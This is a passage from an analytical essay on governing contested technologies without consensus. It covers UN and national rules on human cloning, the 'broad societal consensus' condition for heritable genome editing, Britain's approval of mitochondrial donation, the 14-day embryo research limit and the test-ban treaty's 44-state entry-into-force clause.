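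UNESCO tried again in 2008. By Langlois's account, a group of its independent bioethics experts recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. Several governments then predicted a repeat of the earlier quarrel. Germany and Brazil now opposed starting work on a convention, although Germany had proposed one in 2001. In 2011 some of the experts wanted to vote on a final statement, but their chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. Langlois argues that this practice gave every member a veto. The committee called for a binding ban again in 2015, but by early 2017 UNESCO had taken no steps towards drafting one.

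### National laws in place of a treaty

Countries made their own rules instead. Britain drew the line between the two uses at implantation. A 2001 law made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a womb, with a sentence of up to ten years. Scientists who wanted to clone embryos for research needed a licence from the national fertility regulator and could not keep an embryo for more than fourteen days. The regulator issued its first such licence in 2004, to a team in Newcastle. Japan decided that year to allow research cloning under strict conditions.

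British licensing offers some evidence that a country can permit cloning for research while preventing it for reproduction, since no British laboratory is known to have supplied a cloned embryo for a pregnancy. This was an easy test, however, because few scientists anywhere could make a cloned human embryo that survived for a week.

National laws also leave gaps. Langlois notes that most refer to the technique used to clone Dolly and so don't cover newer ones, and Greely observes that many countries never banned reproductive cloning. The 2026 review *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* finds that international opinion is still against reproductive cloning and that countries still interpret the UN declaration differently.

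### Why there are no cloned children

Several people have claimed success, but no one has substantiated their claims. Antinori and Zavos both announced pregnancies but never a birth. Clonaid was founded by the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens ordered it to clone people. The company announced a baby called Eve in December 2002 and claimed 14 cloned children by 2004, but it let nobody test them independently.

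Research cloning made slow progress. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported deriving stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but investigators found that he had faked the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in cloning research. In 2013 it cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them, and a year later it did so with cells from adults. Other laboratories repeated the work.

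States had given up a treaty because they disagreed about research cloning. Within three years of the final vote, a laboratory technique had largely bypassed that disagreement by making the research less valuable. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 he and James Thomson separately did the same with human cells. The method needs no eggs, destroys no embryos, and could provide tissue matched to the patient, which had been the main attraction of research cloning.

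Technical difficulty is enough to explain why nobody cloned a child during the UN talks. Until 2013 scientists could not keep a cloned human embryo alive long enough to take stem cells from it, let alone start a pregnancy. Technical difficulty has been a weaker explanation since then. In 2018 a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, using cells from a fetus. About 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. If human cloning worked equally well, a clinic would need about 40 embryos for each baby, and two in three pregnancies would fail. A reckless doctor could attempt that, but few women would agree to take part.

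These odds are also a moral reason not to clone humans. In *Don't Clone Humans!* (2001), Jaenisch, a cloning researcher, and Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, gave the failures in animals as their immediate objection, although they opposed copying people in any case. A scientist who holds back because the child might die is responding to both technical difficulty and ethics, so the two causes are hard to separate.

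Demand seems to have been weak. Greely told Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that there is "no good reason" to make human clones. He is still puzzled that no one has tried, since there are grieving parents, ambitious scientists and billionaires who want to live forever, and some countries would not prosecute. Longevity research may yet create new demand. In 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the founders of the start-up R3 Bio wanted to create "brainless clones" of the human body, according to Futurism's *Meat Space*. Silicon Canals reported that the company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones categorically false.

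The prospect of professional disgrace and prison probably deterred some of the few people with the skill to clone a human. It did not stop He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 despite similar disapproval. Gene editing was easier than cloning and offered parents more than a copy of someone who already existed, so low demand and poor odds of success probably explain much of the restraint that people credit to the moral consensus against cloning.

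## Heritable genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

The closest precedent for making AI development wait for ethical agreement is a December 2015 statement on gene-edited babies. A committee of twelve scientists and scholars declared that nobody should create such a child until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. The moral consensus against human cloning had never been seriously tested, because cloning was too difficult. Embryo editing was easier, and a scientist in China tried it within three years. Later committees still opposed creating gene-edited babies but gradually stopped asking for consensus.

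### The 2015 conditions

A new tool, CRISPR-Cas9, had just made it much cheaper to alter DNA. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. As the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a sequence supplied by the researcher. Somatic editing changes cells such as blood cells, so it affects only the patient. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell of the child's body, including the eggs or sperm, which makes it heritable. The enzyme may cut in the wrong place or change only some of the embryo's cells.

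In 2015 researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. American, British and Chinese academies responded by holding a summit in Washington. Its organizing committee said in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that any clinical use of heritable editing, including a trial, would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved "the relevant safety and efficacy issues" and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". It said laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

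Because the second condition referred to a "proposed application", people could agree on one use at a time. Parents hoping to spare a child a fatal disease would not have to wait for the world to decide whether anyone may edit genes for height or intelligence. The UN talks on cloning had failed partly because several governments refused to separate an easy question from a hard one.

The committee did not specify which society had to agree, how broad the consensus had to be, or who would announce it. It accepted that each nation has authority over its own clinics, but added that all nations share the human genome, so "societal" could mean one country or the whole world. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, more than 3,000 scientists from over 50 countries took part in the summit, but the committee spoke only for itself.

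The committee judged that no proposed use yet met its conditions, because researchers had not adequately explored safety, few cases offered a compelling benefit, and many nations banned the practice. Treating bans as evidence that consensus is missing could make the consensus condition hard to meet. A parliament that kept its ban while waiting for consensus would give every other parliament a reason to keep waiting. The committee may have seen this danger, since it asked for regular reviews as science and opinion changed.

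### From agreement to public input

Fourteen months later, the two American academies that had co-hosted the summit published *Human Genome Editing* (2017), a report by a new committee. It concluded that trials might be permissible if they met ten criteria. Among other things, there would have to be no reasonable alternative, and doctors could target only a serious disease and change the gene only to a version already common in healthy people. They would also need plans to follow the children and their descendants. The public would take part in continuing reviews of the benefits and risks, but it no longer had to agree before a trial could begin.

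The requirement that there be no reasonable alternative rules out most couples, because clinics can already test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and transfer one that has not inherited the disease. This fails only in unusual cases, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease, so every embryo will inherit it, or when a couple produces too few healthy embryos.

The 2017 committee conceded that terms such as "serious disease" are vague and that societies would interpret them differently. It also expected people to accept the criteria for different reasons. Supporters could see them as responsible science, while doubters might think them strict enough to prevent the harms they feared. Some opponents might conclude that no trial could meet the criteria. The US Senate had approved the Geneva Protocol on a similar basis.

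Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist who had served on the 2015 committee, considered the report a reversal. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, Baylis (2017) objects that most of the 2017 report's authors had not signed the 2015 statement. The 2015 committee had left open whether anyone should make heritable changes. She argues that the 2017 committee answered that question for serious disease and left the public to discuss enhancement, or edits that go beyond preventing illness. She suspects that scientific prestige and a lucrative market influenced the change.

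*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation of the same shift, in which "impermissible as long as risks have not been determined" was becoming "permissible if risks are accurately determined". The second wording treats safety as sufficient, whereas the first leaves room for society to refuse a safe technique.

### He Jiankui and the missing certifier

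In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the experiment for its weak medical justification, poor design, secrecy and failure to protect the people involved. It concluded that heritable editing was still irresponsible, but that it was time to define a "translational pathway", meaning the steps from laboratory work to clinical trials. It did not repeat the demand for broad societal consensus. It expected public acceptance to vary between jurisdictions, and policies to vary with it.

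Many critics nevertheless accused the scientist of violating an international consensus. Baylis shows in *Human Genome Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) that they meant at least three different things by this.

Some used "broad societal consensus" to mean a political consensus, as expressed in national laws. A 2014 survey of 39 countries found legal bans in 25 and bans in official guidelines in four more. The United States prevented trials by forbidding its drug regulator to review them, and the rules in the other nine were unclear. Twenty-nine countries had also ratified the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which prohibits interventions intended to change the genomes of a person's descendants.

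Baylis and three colleagues published a larger survey in 2020 that covered 106 countries. *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* (Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the survey found no country that explicitly permitted heritable editing. Some countries had exceptions or ambiguous rules, and for others the researchers could not readily find any rules. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing, counts at least 70 countries that categorically prohibit it. These figures are good evidence that governments agree on not permitting the practice now, but they don't show how many would keep a ban if editing became safe.

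Other critics meant a consensus among scientists, but scientists agreed less than these critics implied, since some wanted a moratorium and others wanted a route to trials. A third group cited the 2015 statement itself. That statement required societal agreement before anyone proceeded, and there was not yet agreement on any use. The scientist had therefore broken a rule to wait for consensus, rather than defied a consensus that society had already reached.

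Nobody had the job of enforcing the rule. *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports that at least half a dozen scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy in advance and kept the secret at his request. Xafis and colleagues point out that a scientist abroad who was not a collaborator had no clear channel for reporting the experiment. Such a person might not know the local rules either. An earlier warning might have stopped the work, since the authorities acted quickly once journalists exposed it.

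In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. According to *Human genome editing* (Townsend, 2020), the conviction depended on his lack of a medical licence. The experiment broke Chinese administrative rules and ethical guidelines, but no civil or criminal law forbade it, so a licensed doctor might have escaped conviction. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

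The case shows that a widely repeated norm could not stop someone who worked in secret, but it is weaker evidence that the norm had no effect. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced openly that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and no birth followed. International disapproval probably made it easier for the ministry to take that position, but the position still had to come from a body with authority over Russian clinics.

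### A five-year halt and national consensus

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a firmer arrangement in the journal *Nature*. Eric Lander, president of the Broad Institute research centre, led the group. Baylis and two leading CRISPR researchers were also members. They asked governments to pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, and suggested five years. Laboratory research and somatic treatments would continue.

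Once the period ended, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, joined an international discussion of whether the use was justified, and established broad societal consensus among its own people. The 2015 statement had combined the question of when to end the worldwide halt with the question of whether to allow a particular use. The group separated them, so that the halt would end on a set date and each nation would then decide about each use. Other countries could criticise the decision but not veto it.

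David Baltimore, who had chaired the first two summits, agreed that editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but he saw no need for a moratorium and, by Cohen's account, had called such a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist in London, thought national laws already amounted to a global ban and feared that the word "moratorium" might discourage research funding. Lander accepted that something like a moratorium already existed, but he wanted countries to admit it and discuss what should come next. He expected them to enforce their pledges through "international opprobrium".

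Another objection was that a halt would not have changed what happened in China. Sarah Norcross, director of the charity that publishes BioNews, makes this point in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. The scientist had acted secretly and ignored an existing, clear consensus against clinical use. A supporter could reply that a formal pledge would give colleagues and regulators a clearer reason to intervene, although someone would still need to report the violation.

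Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, worried about a moratorium of "indefinite length". Getz and Dellaire, in the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, call this a straw man because the proposed moratorium was temporary. That is true of the worldwide pledge, but the national consensus requirement had no end date. A country whose citizens never agreed would have kept prohibiting the technique, and some supporters hoped for that. The Center for Genetics and Society predicted in *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* that careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban.

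Governments never adopted the five-year pledge. If they had done so in March 2019, it would have expired in March 2024.

### The academies settle on national decisions

After the Hong Kong summit, the American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission to work out how a country could move towards clinical use. Its first recommendation, which the International Science Council reproduces, was that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make edits reliably without unwanted changes. The second called for "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to allow clinical use. This requirement is easier to meet than consensus, because a country can show that it has held a dialogue even if its citizens still disagree at the end.

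The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) left the decision to individual countries but proposed an international body to consider each major new threshold, such as a move to a different kind of use. This body would have resembled the certifier that the 2015 statement lacked, although it could only have made recommendations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Heritable human genome editing* points out that the National Academies' commission framed its task as the clinical evaluation of a new medical technology. Such an evaluation can fully answer how to proceed while leaving others to decide whether to proceed.

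The World Health Organization (WHO) published its own governance framework in 2021 and planned to review progress after three years. It had not published that review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026), which describes global governance as fragmented and largely voluntary.

By the third summit, in London, consensus was no longer among the minimum conditions. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time." Before use, the technique would have to meet reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, be legal, and have been developed and tested under rigorous oversight. The statement said that public debate was continuing and was important to deciding whether to use the technology. But a legislature could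 now satisfy the legal requirement by passing a law, and anyone could check whether it had.

### Ten years, or until further conditions hold

In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of cases that would need heritable editing and "the absence of global ethical consensus". Although missing consensus was one reason for the proposed moratorium, its end date did not depend on reaching consensus.

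The three groups also wanted stronger legal bans and restricted access to equipment (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The alliance represents more than 400 members, including companies that develop somatic treatments. Its members have a commercial interest in keeping the public from confusing their work with edited babies, but their safety concerns may still be valid. The declaration has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

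By November 2025 the same organisations were describing the end point differently. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they insist that the technique stay off-limits until the world has robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety across several generations, including studies in other primates. Macaques take about four years to mature, so three generations could take more than a decade even if every experiment succeeded on the first attempt. The groups add that ethical concerns would remain even then. A country that followed the May text would know when to reconsider, but under the November text it might have to extend the halt in 2035.

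The November statement responded to news that companies wanted to commercialise embryo editing. One of them, the San Francisco start-up Preventive, had announced nearly $30 million in funding that autumn. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes another, Origin Genomics in New York, which is using laboratory cells to test its method for repairing disease genes. Its founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting such genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

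If Origin succeeds, it will have addressed the first of the 2015 conditions. No company can meet the second by running experiments, and the later statements give Origin little reason to try. The main obstacle to its treating patients in the United States is federal law, which Congress could change by an ordinary majority.

### Whether a society can reach consensus

Alta Charo, an American law professor who helped lead the 2017 committee, rejected the idea of a worldwide consensus. In remarks that Baylis quotes in Issues in Science and Technology, Charo asked whether people would establish it by majority, polling or voting, and concluded that it is "simply impossible". Charo also accused some critics of using the phrase to demand an indefinite moratorium without describing what would end it.

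In the Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, the bioethicist Chapman reaches a similar conclusion about single countries. People who give embryos the moral status of persons will object whenever a clinic discards one. Others fear that editing will make society less willing to accommodate disabled people. Even those who accept editing to prevent serious disease may disagree over whether a higher risk of cancer in adulthood is serious enough. The same edit might bring one child into the normal range and enhance another. Better safety data would not resolve these disputes.

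Baylis replies that such critics have the wrong standard in mind. She cares most about how people reach consensus, which she does not equate with unanimity or majority rule. She gives three examples. In a Navajo practice, people discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their view. Quakers look for a shared direction that not every member has to support fully. At a women's peace camp, consensus meant that nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing.

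All three groups can reach a decision while some members still have doubts, much as diplomats can under the consensus rule. But their members know one another, can tell when an opponent has stopped objecting, and usually want the group to stay together. Eight billion people have no comparable way to tell when an argument is over. Baylis admitted in 2017 that she could not fully explain how anyone would recognise a broad societal consensus, though she was confident that people could work it out.

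Her best reply, in a comment that the Hastings Center printed below Chapman's essay, is that the first condition, "safe enough," is also a matter of judgment. Someone will have to defend the claim that a first trial is safe enough, just as someone will have to defend the claim that society has settled its debate. If vagueness disqualifies the second condition, it also counts against the first. But regulators can make the first more precise by setting a maximum rate of unintended edits and testing against it, and they have long experience of approving risky first trials. They have no similar practice for certifying that a society agrees.

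Baylis also argues that broad consensus has been reached before, citing the fourteen-day limit on embryo research and the prohibition of reproductive cloning. Both are mainly agreements to set limits, whereas the 2015 condition required people to agree to cross one, which is harder when many object in principle. She regards any consensus as a temporary balance that new events can upset. That is realistic, but a society that changed its mind could not undo edits that children had already inherited.

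### Who takes part in the discussion

Large consultations cost money and need experienced staff. A rule that recognises only consensus reached through them therefore favours rich democracies. A poorer country could be unable to approve a treatment its people wanted, and countries whose governments decide without open consultation might never qualify.

Xafis and colleagues go further and want people to stop using the phrase "broad societal consensus". In 2017 almost 44% of the world's population lived on less than $5.50 a day, and many people lack the time, schooling or security to join a debate about embryos. Calling the result a consensus of society would hide that they had no part in it. Baylis's models may make this worse, because people who never learn of the discussion cannot object, and others might take their silence for assent.

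A defender of the condition can answer that exclusion is a reason to bring more people in. Without the condition, legislators, scientists and companies decide, and the poor are no better represented among them. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) proposes an "informed adaptive consensus", which experts would revise as the science changes and which journals, funders and clinics would enforce. The plan's advantage is that these bodies already exist and can refuse to publish or pay for unethical work, but it gives lay people an even smaller role, which leaves it open to the objection about exclusion.

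Thaldar, Shozi and Kamwendo (2021) argue in *Culture and context* that Western perspectives dominate the debate over heritable genome editing, and that imposing categorical moral limits on other countries amounts to "ethical imperialism". They favour a distinctly less restrictive approach for South Africa. If worldwide consensus were required, South Africans could withhold their agreement from a Western proposal to permit editing, but they could not permit it in their own country until everyone else agreed.

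Several writers would keep the discussions but drop the requirement that they end in agreement. Neuhaus, in the Hastings Center's *Should We Edit the Human Germline?* (2018), thinks the summits were really seeking a compromise, meaning provisional rules that scientists would follow in good faith without sharing a moral basis for them. A Dutch project held 27 public dialogues between 2019 and 2021 and has since begun a second round. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024), in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, explain that the organizers aim to help people "agree and disagree more precisely" and to pass what they learn to elected politicians, who make the decisions.

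Townsend supports engagement for similar reasons, though she doubts it will produce a true consensus. She adds that public agreement does not make a policy right. A large majority could approve something that violates a minority's rights, so even a country that met the consensus condition would need other limits.

### How Britain approved mitochondrial donation

While this debate went on, Britain authorised another heritable change to human embryos. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease. In the version of the procedure used in Britain, doctors fertilise an egg from the mother and one from a donor, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child gets its nuclear DNA from the parents and nearly all of its mitochondria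 from the donor. A daughter can pass these mitochondria on to her own children.

This does not rewrite any gene, so some people do not count it as genome editing. Baylis treats it as a heritable modification. She points out in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists had previously agreed not to start pregnancies with genetically manipulated embryos. In her account, British scientists "broke ranks" and pressed their government to change the law.

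Britain prohibited the practice by default. A 2008 amendment to the law on fertility treatment allowed ministers to propose regulations that would lift the ban for this purpose. The fertility regulator ran a public consultation in 2012 and 2013 and reported general support, while expert panels repeatedly reviewed the safety evidence. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords followed by 280 to 48.

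About three-quarters of the members of the Commons who voted were in favour. That would meet a typical threshold for consensus in a Delphi study, and it might satisfy Baylis's idea of a consensus that falls short of unanimity, at least for one nation. But Parliament needed only a simple majority, so the 128 opponents could not keep the ban in place.

After the vote, the regulator approved the technique for cautious use in December 2016. It considers each patient's case separately, so clinics have no general permission to use the technique. The 2020 commission thought this arrangement could be an informative model for editing. Its National Academies report lists the main features, including restriction to serious disease, a licence for each case, long-term follow-up of the children and a ban on other uses. If early results had been bad, the regulator could have refused the next application.

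In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children to seven women. All were healthy at birth, with faulty mitochondria either undetectable or at levels unlikely to cause disease. Doctors will need to follow them for years, since those levels can rise as a child grows. The births came ten years after the vote, so deciding nationally did not lead to a rush. The delay came from reviews, licensing and laboratory work, which could all continue while people elsewhere still disagreed.

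It helped that a mistake would have harmed only a few families and spread slowly, if at all. Britain could accept that risk without exposing other countries to much of it. Other countries have a stronger claim to a say in the decision when one country's mistake could cause immediate harm everywhere.

British rules also had no force abroad. A New York clinic had already used a related technique to create an embryo, which it transferred to the mother in Mexico to avoid breaking American law. A boy was born in April 2016. A clinic in Kyiv used another version to treat infertility, a use Britain does not permit, and a baby was born there in 2017.

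## Limits that did not wait for moral agreement: fourteen days and forty-four states

The British law that Parliament amended to allow mitochondrial donation also bars scientists from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. Scientists have worked under this limit since 1990, although the people who proposed it never agreed on what an embryo is. By contrast, a 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine still have not.

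### How a divided committee chose a number

In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock whether to permit in vitro fertilisation (IVF) at all. The first IVF baby was four years old, and embryo research had no legal limit. Warnock (2017) recalls that the law that followed was entirely new.

Improving IVF required research that would destroy embryos. Three of the sixteen committee members signed a dissent opposing all such research, and four more objected to creating embryos for it. In its 1984 report, the committee could therefore say only that "a majority of us" thought research should continue (quoted in The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*). The majority asked how people ought to treat an embryo, rather than when a person begins to exist, and concluded that embryos deserved enough protection to make unlicensed research a crime.

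Warnock proposed a number of days rather than a stage of development because she wanted a limit that people could apply consistently and monitor, as Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains. Two embryologists might disagree about whether a faint groove had appeared in an embryo, but "everyone can count up to 14", as Warnock said (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

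She also had a biological reason for choosing fourteen. A groove called the primitive streak forms at about that age, and cells move inwards along it to make a new layer of the body. Until then, an embryo can split into identical twins. Each streak marks one potential body, so someone who believes that only individuals have moral claims can argue that an embryo has none before the streak forms. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* calls twinning an odd basis for the rule, since no embryo in a research laboratory will become an individual anyway.

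People could support the same limit for other reasons. In 1979, an American government advisory board had proposed fourteen days because an embryo normally finishes implanting in the womb by then. Others cared that an embryo at that stage had no nervous system and could not feel pain. Someone who thought all embryo research was killing could reject all these reasons and still prefer a fourteen-day limit to no limit, which was the alternative until Parliament acted.

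Many opponents hoped for more than that. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Five years later the government gave Parliament a choice between a ban and research under licence, and the Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193. The law took effect even though more than a third of those voting had wanted a ban.

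The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It specifies, in wording that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes, that the streak counts as having appeared by the end of fourteen days, not including time in storage. A regulator can enforce this by checking dates and freezer records, whatever its inspectors believe about embryos. Many other countries adopted the same limit.

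### When laboratories reached day thirteen

For most of the 14-day rule's history nobody could have broken it, because embryos outside the body survived for only about seven days (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then ended the experiments because of the limit. The New York team was following a professional guideline, since no American federal law set a limit.

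Some scientists soon asked for a longer limit. Warnock told The Observer that they should first make full use of the fourteen days they had, and warned that opponents of embryo research would use any attempt to extend the limit to attack the whole practice.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, removed growing embryos past fourteen days from its list of activities that nobody should undertake. It set no new maximum, and suggested that specialist committees could consider such projects one at a time where the law allowed them and there was "broad public support". This condition was close to the 2015 one on gene editing, and it too didn't specify how anyone would measure the support. The 1990 Act still applied to British scientists, so the change gave them no new freedom.

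In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended extending the limit on human embryo research to 28 days. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports the hope that research would explain more about miscarriage and genetic conditions. The HFEA acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others wanted more work done within the existing limit first.

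Both sides claimed public support. The campaign group Right To Life UK accused the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours extending the limit, cited opinion surveys from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023, which all suggested that the British public was open to an extension. Consultation respondents are self-selected, so the surveys are the better guide to general opinion. Neither the consultation nor the surveys would have settled the matter if Parliament had needed a consensus.

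On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished its own review and recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. Scientists who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence. The change needs new legislation, and the limit is still 14 days.

### Whether a limit that moves is still a limit

Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, objects that the fourteen-day rule restrained almost nobody while scientists were unable to break it, and that they asked to change it once it began to restrain them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Smajdor suggests the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". The public hears about the benefits of extension from scientists, who stand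 to gain most directly from it.

This is a fair description of the years before 2016. Since then the limit has held for a decade, even though some people have had the skill and the motive to pass it. The Progress Educational Trust complains that it even discourages projects that would stop just short of day 14, because researchers find it harder to get permission and funding for them. The proposed replacement is another numerical limit in the same statute, and only Parliament can enact it. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, says that the Nuffield review consulted the public, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people, rather than leaving the question to scientists.

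Smajdor's objection is harder to answer when applied to the reason for choosing 30 days. The primitive streak cannot justify that limit. The Nuffield Council chose it so that scientists could study early organs and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Greely would likewise set the limit to cover the first four or five weeks, when laboratory embryos are most useful because embryos of that age from miscarriages and abortions are very hard to obtain. A limit drawn around the research scientists want to do will rarely stop them, so if Parliament accepts 30 days, a better test of the limit will come when a laboratory reaches day 29.

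A limit counted in days may also fail to cover embryo models. Scientists now make these from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, so there is no fertilisation to count from. Greely treats these models as a separate problem that needs its own rule.

### Why the test-ban treaty names 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, but the prohibition will not be legally in force until the treaty's 44-state condition is met. Meeting that condition would start a ban rather than lift one.

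Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India objected, so the talks ended in August 1996 without agreement. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes how the treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote. The Assembly did so by 158 votes to 3. Under the adopted text, however, India could still prevent the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

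According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the 44 states are the members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. Most of them had no nuclear weapons. Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* explains that Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted eight particular states to join before the treaty bound anyone: the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), India, Israel and Pakistan. When Britain suggested a formula that covered only those eight, India, China and Israel complained that it singled them out, so the treaty used a longer list as a more polite way to include them.

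The motive for this was sensible, since a country that stops testing while its rival continues may fall behind. But negotiators had less rigid ways to address that risk. The United States was willing to settle for 40 ratifications as long as they included the five nuclear powers. Australia suggested letting the states that had ratified meet after two years to decide whether to apply the treaty among themselves. Iran proposed requiring ratification by 65 states from a list of 68, and delegates immediately pointed out that the missing three could be states with nuclear weapons.

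In June 1996 the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a compromise. If not all the listed states had ratified within five years, 75 ratifications would bring the treaty into force about six months later, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference, which could then decide by a two-thirds majority. Russia and Britain rejected it. More than 75 states had ratified by early 2002, so under Ramaker's plan the treaty would probably have been in force for over twenty years, though only for states that had joined and not chosen to defer.

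Naming India may also have made it less willing to join. When an earlier draft required ratification by a list of states that included India, the Indian government denounced the clause as coercive and withdrew its stations from the treaty's monitoring network. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) says the main obstacle at the time was India's refusal to accept what it called "an unequal treaty."

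### The nine that are missing

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Tonga had become the last Pacific state to ratify that July, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, but it is not one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) lists the nine of those 44 that had not ratified.

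| State | Position on the treaty | Last declared test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | 1992 |
| China | Signed, not ratified | 1996 |
| Russia | Signed, withdrew its ratification in 2023 | 1990, as the Soviet Union |
| Egypt, Iran, Israel | Signed, not ratified | None |
| India, Pakistan | Not signed | 1998 |
| North Korea | Not signed | 2017 |

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48; approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that the United States might need tests to modernise its arsenal. Russia ratified the treaty the following year. President Putin revoked that ratification in November 2023, and his government cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The number of required states that had not ratified rose from eight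 to nine, 27 years after the treaty opened for signature.

The 44-state condition is precise, and anyone can check it against a public list. It is hard to meet because every state on the list must ratify. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, needed ratification by any 65 states. Real governments also watch one another, and one refusal can give the next government an excuse not to ratify.

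The treaty's supporters cannot easily change the clause either. States can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force, so they cannot use an amendment to shorten the list of states that must ratify it first. States that have ratified can hold conferences on speeding up entry into force, but Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* shows that they can only agree there, by consensus, on ways to encourage the others to ratify.

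### Restraint without a treaty in force

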